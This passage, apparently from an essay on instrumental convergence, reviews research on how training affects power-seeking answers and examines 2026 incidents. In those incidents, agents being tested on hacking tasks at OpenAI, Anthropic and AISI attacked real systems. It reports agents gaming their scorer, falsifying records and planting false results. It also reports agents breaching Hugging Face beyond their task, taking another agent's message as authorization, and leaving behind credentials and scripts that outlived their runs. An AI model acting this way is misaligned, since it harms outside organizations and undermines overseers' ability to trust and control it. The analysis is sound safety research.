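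Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the same 76 scenarios to study the effect of training. If capable goal-seekers tend to seek power, one might expect a model to do so more as training rewards it for succeeding at tasks. They tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have released copies saved at many points during training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewarded it whenever a program could confirm that its answer was correct, for instance in mathematics or coding.

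The rate of instrumental answers was 25.0 per cent after the first stage and 38.2 per cent after the second. It reached 46.1 per cent early in the third stage, at step 200, and then fell to 11.8 per cent in the finished model. Between the first stage and the finished model, the answer changed from instrumental to harmless in 13 scenarios and from harmless to instrumental in 3. If both changes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent between the same two points.

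Alparslan and colleagues checked whether the tone of the prompts could explain the pattern. They labelled 41 scenarios as harmful in tone and 35 as neutral, and also marked those that served a social good or presented people as obstacles. Together these labels explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. The decline remained after they removed the pattern in the scores that best distinguished harmful prompts from neutral ones. This second check adds little, because the average score of all 16 copies stayed the same to three decimal places, which would happen automatically if the calculation centred the scores first. But every copy answered the same prompts, so tone can't have caused the change unless training altered how the model responds to tone.

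Disagreement between judges is a more serious limitation. A second judge agreed with the first on 69 per cent of answers on average, but on only 55 per cent at the peak and 88 per cent for the finished model. The decline to the finished model is therefore better established than the height of the peak. The decline fits the scope premise, since lasting power is of little use to a model solving a maths problem that a program can check. But Alparslan and colleagues note that the model may have become less likely to express such reasoning without losing the tendency behind it.

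Scores on written scenarios do not measure how often agents misbehave. The finished OLMo model gave instrumental answers to 11.8 per cent of the scenarios, whereas the agents in *Instrumental Choices* took a forbidden shortcut in 2.0 per cent of runs when the rules were clear and the official route was open. The two studies used different models, situations and definitions, and none of these experiments gives the same model the same dilemma both as a written scenario and as a task to carry out. Written scenarios can exaggerate the problem, because they often hint at the behaviour and the answers have no consequences, but they can also hide it, since a model may know which answer people approve of.

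The records of the Gemini follow-up contain some examples of this second kind. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash acknowledged that moving credits between teams was outside the standard procedure, then moved 500 credits. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed a transfer to respect the rule against it, later decided that the other team's credits were an internal resource, and made the transfer again. These examples show that a model can state a rule correctly during a task and still break it a few steps later, but a few selected runs can't show how common this is. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against the user in their experiments.

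## Incidents in which agents went beyond their task

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents they were testing on hacking exercises had acted against real computer systems outside the test. These cases bear on instrumental convergence if the agents sought access because it would help with their objective. It also matters whether they sought anything that would still be useful after the task.

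### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can attack software. Each task gives the agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

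In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

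The prompt told each agent to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. But some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on a message board the agents had improvised on an internal server, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of this difference may be due to time, because agents that worked longer were also more likely to find the board. In *Instrumental Choices*, too, agents broke rules most often when the official route was blocked.

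Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the program. But they had read the paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. So they looked for ways to make a false solution look genuine, such as tampering with their records or with the grading. This led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked.

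About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
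| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail and found the two motives hard to separate. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that the agents were looking for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. On either account, the agents wanted access so they could pass the test.

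Access could not have helped the agents. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent obtained its flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the attack did not improve their scores. This does not count against the planning premise, since a planner acts on what it expects to be useful. But many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and joined in the hope of finding something interesting. OpenAI describes some as pursuing access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the whole group. This resembles instrumental convergence, but it could also be a learned habit, as with the maze agent that collected a useless key.

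### What the agents were aiming at

The breach is strong evidence that the agents' objective can't be read directly from the prompt. Their instructions were to exploit a program in a particular way, but many agents were trying to get a passing score any way they could. Inferring this objective from the breach alone would be circular, but OpenAI also looked for similar behaviour in the model's training.

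In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it into its answer and received a reward. In another, the agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a test website that had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the computer and changed the time directly. OpenAI reports that it rewarded such behaviour, and that agents probed systems outside their task more often as one of the training runs went on. This supports the view that the agents had learned to satisfy whatever check decided their reward. However, OpenAI chose the examples after the incident and had improved its monitoring to find such behaviour.

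Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One continued anyway, explaining, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Some agents refused to take part. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system.

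An agent could also stop holding back when another agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to interfere with Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization. Instrumental convergence doesn't explain this step well, since the first agent had learned nothing new about how access would help with its task. It may have taken the message as an instruction.

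OpenAI later tested how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. This result is preliminary and comes from the developer's own tests, but it is consistent with the effect of clear instructions in the shutdown experiments.

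### What lasted longer than a run

Some agents volunteered for experiments that could crash their run or make them fail their task, because the results would help other agents. We would expect agents that wanted power for their own future use to protect their runs instead. Organizers mostly recruited agents that had little of their budget left. Some volunteers thought they had already ruined their chance of passing, because their transcripts showed that they had seen the flag too early. One agent with a very large remaining budget was reluctant, but eventually reasoned that its utility might already be near zero and that a sacrifice was rational.

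This makes sense for an agent that can no longer succeed, but its own task gives it no reason to help others. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate when they had a tool for it, and thinks the habit carried over to situations where they didn't. Bostrom's point about software may also be relevant, since an agent's survival matters less if others keep pursuing the same goal. The agents had different tasks, but many shared the goal of defeating the scorer.

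Some agents prepared for the time after their own runs. One passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a larger budget. Others set up scripts to report on the scorer after they had submitted their answers. These scripts were for other agents working on ExploitGym at the same time, so they show an aim wider than a single run but not necessarily a lasting goal.

Access also passed between agents that had no common plan. On 19 July, agents based on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the internal server, and used them to regain administrator access during a separate test. This resembles the earlier example of credentials left in a shared folder.

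Deleting what agents leave behind may not be enough. After an earlier break-in, OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July, which erased an older message board, but agents set up new boards on 8 July. The research model had gone through training while the old board existed. OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made the agents more likely to think of setting up new boards. Withdrawing access between tasks would not remove this tendency.

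Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from people. The agents' attempts to falsify records were aimed at the automated scorer. At least 96 transcripts contained false results that agents had planted, all of them small tests. When Hugging Face cut off access, some agents waited or told the others that their credentials no longer worked, which suggests that they weren't protecting a long-term plan from human interference. But the search would have missed well-hidden deception, and no agent reported the attack to a human.

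### The AISI and Anthropic cases

AISI found a similar problem in tests from 25 to 28 July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. The agents' objective was to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Cyber Daily quotes AISI's finding that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, with 19 actions in total. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

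The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real harm, according to its technical paper as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what not to do on the internet. The case is therefore closer to the experiments with vague rules than to those with clear ones.

The agents acted while working on the challenge, which suggests that they expected their actions to help, though a count of actions isn't enough to confirm this for each one. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI as seeing "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". Deception can be useful even in a task that lasts a few hours, so it does not by itself suggest a goal beyond the challenge.

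On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Tarre (2026) explains in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a system to find a hidden flag. Their instructions described a simulated environment without internet access, but a third party had misconfigured the environment, so the models could reach real computers.

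The models had therefore been asked to break in, and doing so served the objective as they understood it. At first, this looks like a mistake about the world, as in Carlsmith's example of the trading program. It becomes more serious if a model finds good evidence that the target is real and continues. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that each of the three models involved behaved differently once such evidence emerged. The exercise gave them no reason to keep access after finding the flag.

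### Why these cases give no base rate

The AISI figures give a rate of 8.2 per cent of runs. Willison quotes Anthropic as having reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them, about 1 in 23,500. The first rate is more than 1,900 times the second, but this is little evidence about the models, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, while Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude might have obtained it. To compare the rates, we would need to know in how many of Anthropic's runs Claude could actually reach the internet.

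It is also hard to estimate from OpenAI's numbers how often agents go beyond their task. OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were probably a few per cent of the total. But of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined. The agents shared discoveries and gave one another assignments, so the attack was closer to a single event than to 700 independent decisions.

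The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, although the earliest of its incidents had happened in April. Anthropic says the two organizations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. Other incidents may have gone unnoticed, but we can't estimate how many from the known ones.

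All three cases began as hacking exercises, so they may be weak evidence about how agents behave when doing office work. The agents had instructions to attack something, and testers had removed safeguards that would normally discourage it. OpenAI's training records include a partial counterexample from May. An agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open without the internet, so it tried to break through an internal server to get them. The task had nothing to do with hacking, but it was again an impossible task in training, and OpenAI doesn't say how many agents in the same position stopped.

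Most reports of the incidents come from the organizations involved. OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in how people see their models, and AISI was reporting on its own test. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that OpenAI updated its early report to add that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. The METR investigation is more independent, and METR took no payment for it. But OpenAI set the dates it covered, could remove non-public information and limited how much of the agents' reasoning the report could quote. METR says the removed information was not important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

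The investigators also relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made its motives look better. The investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.
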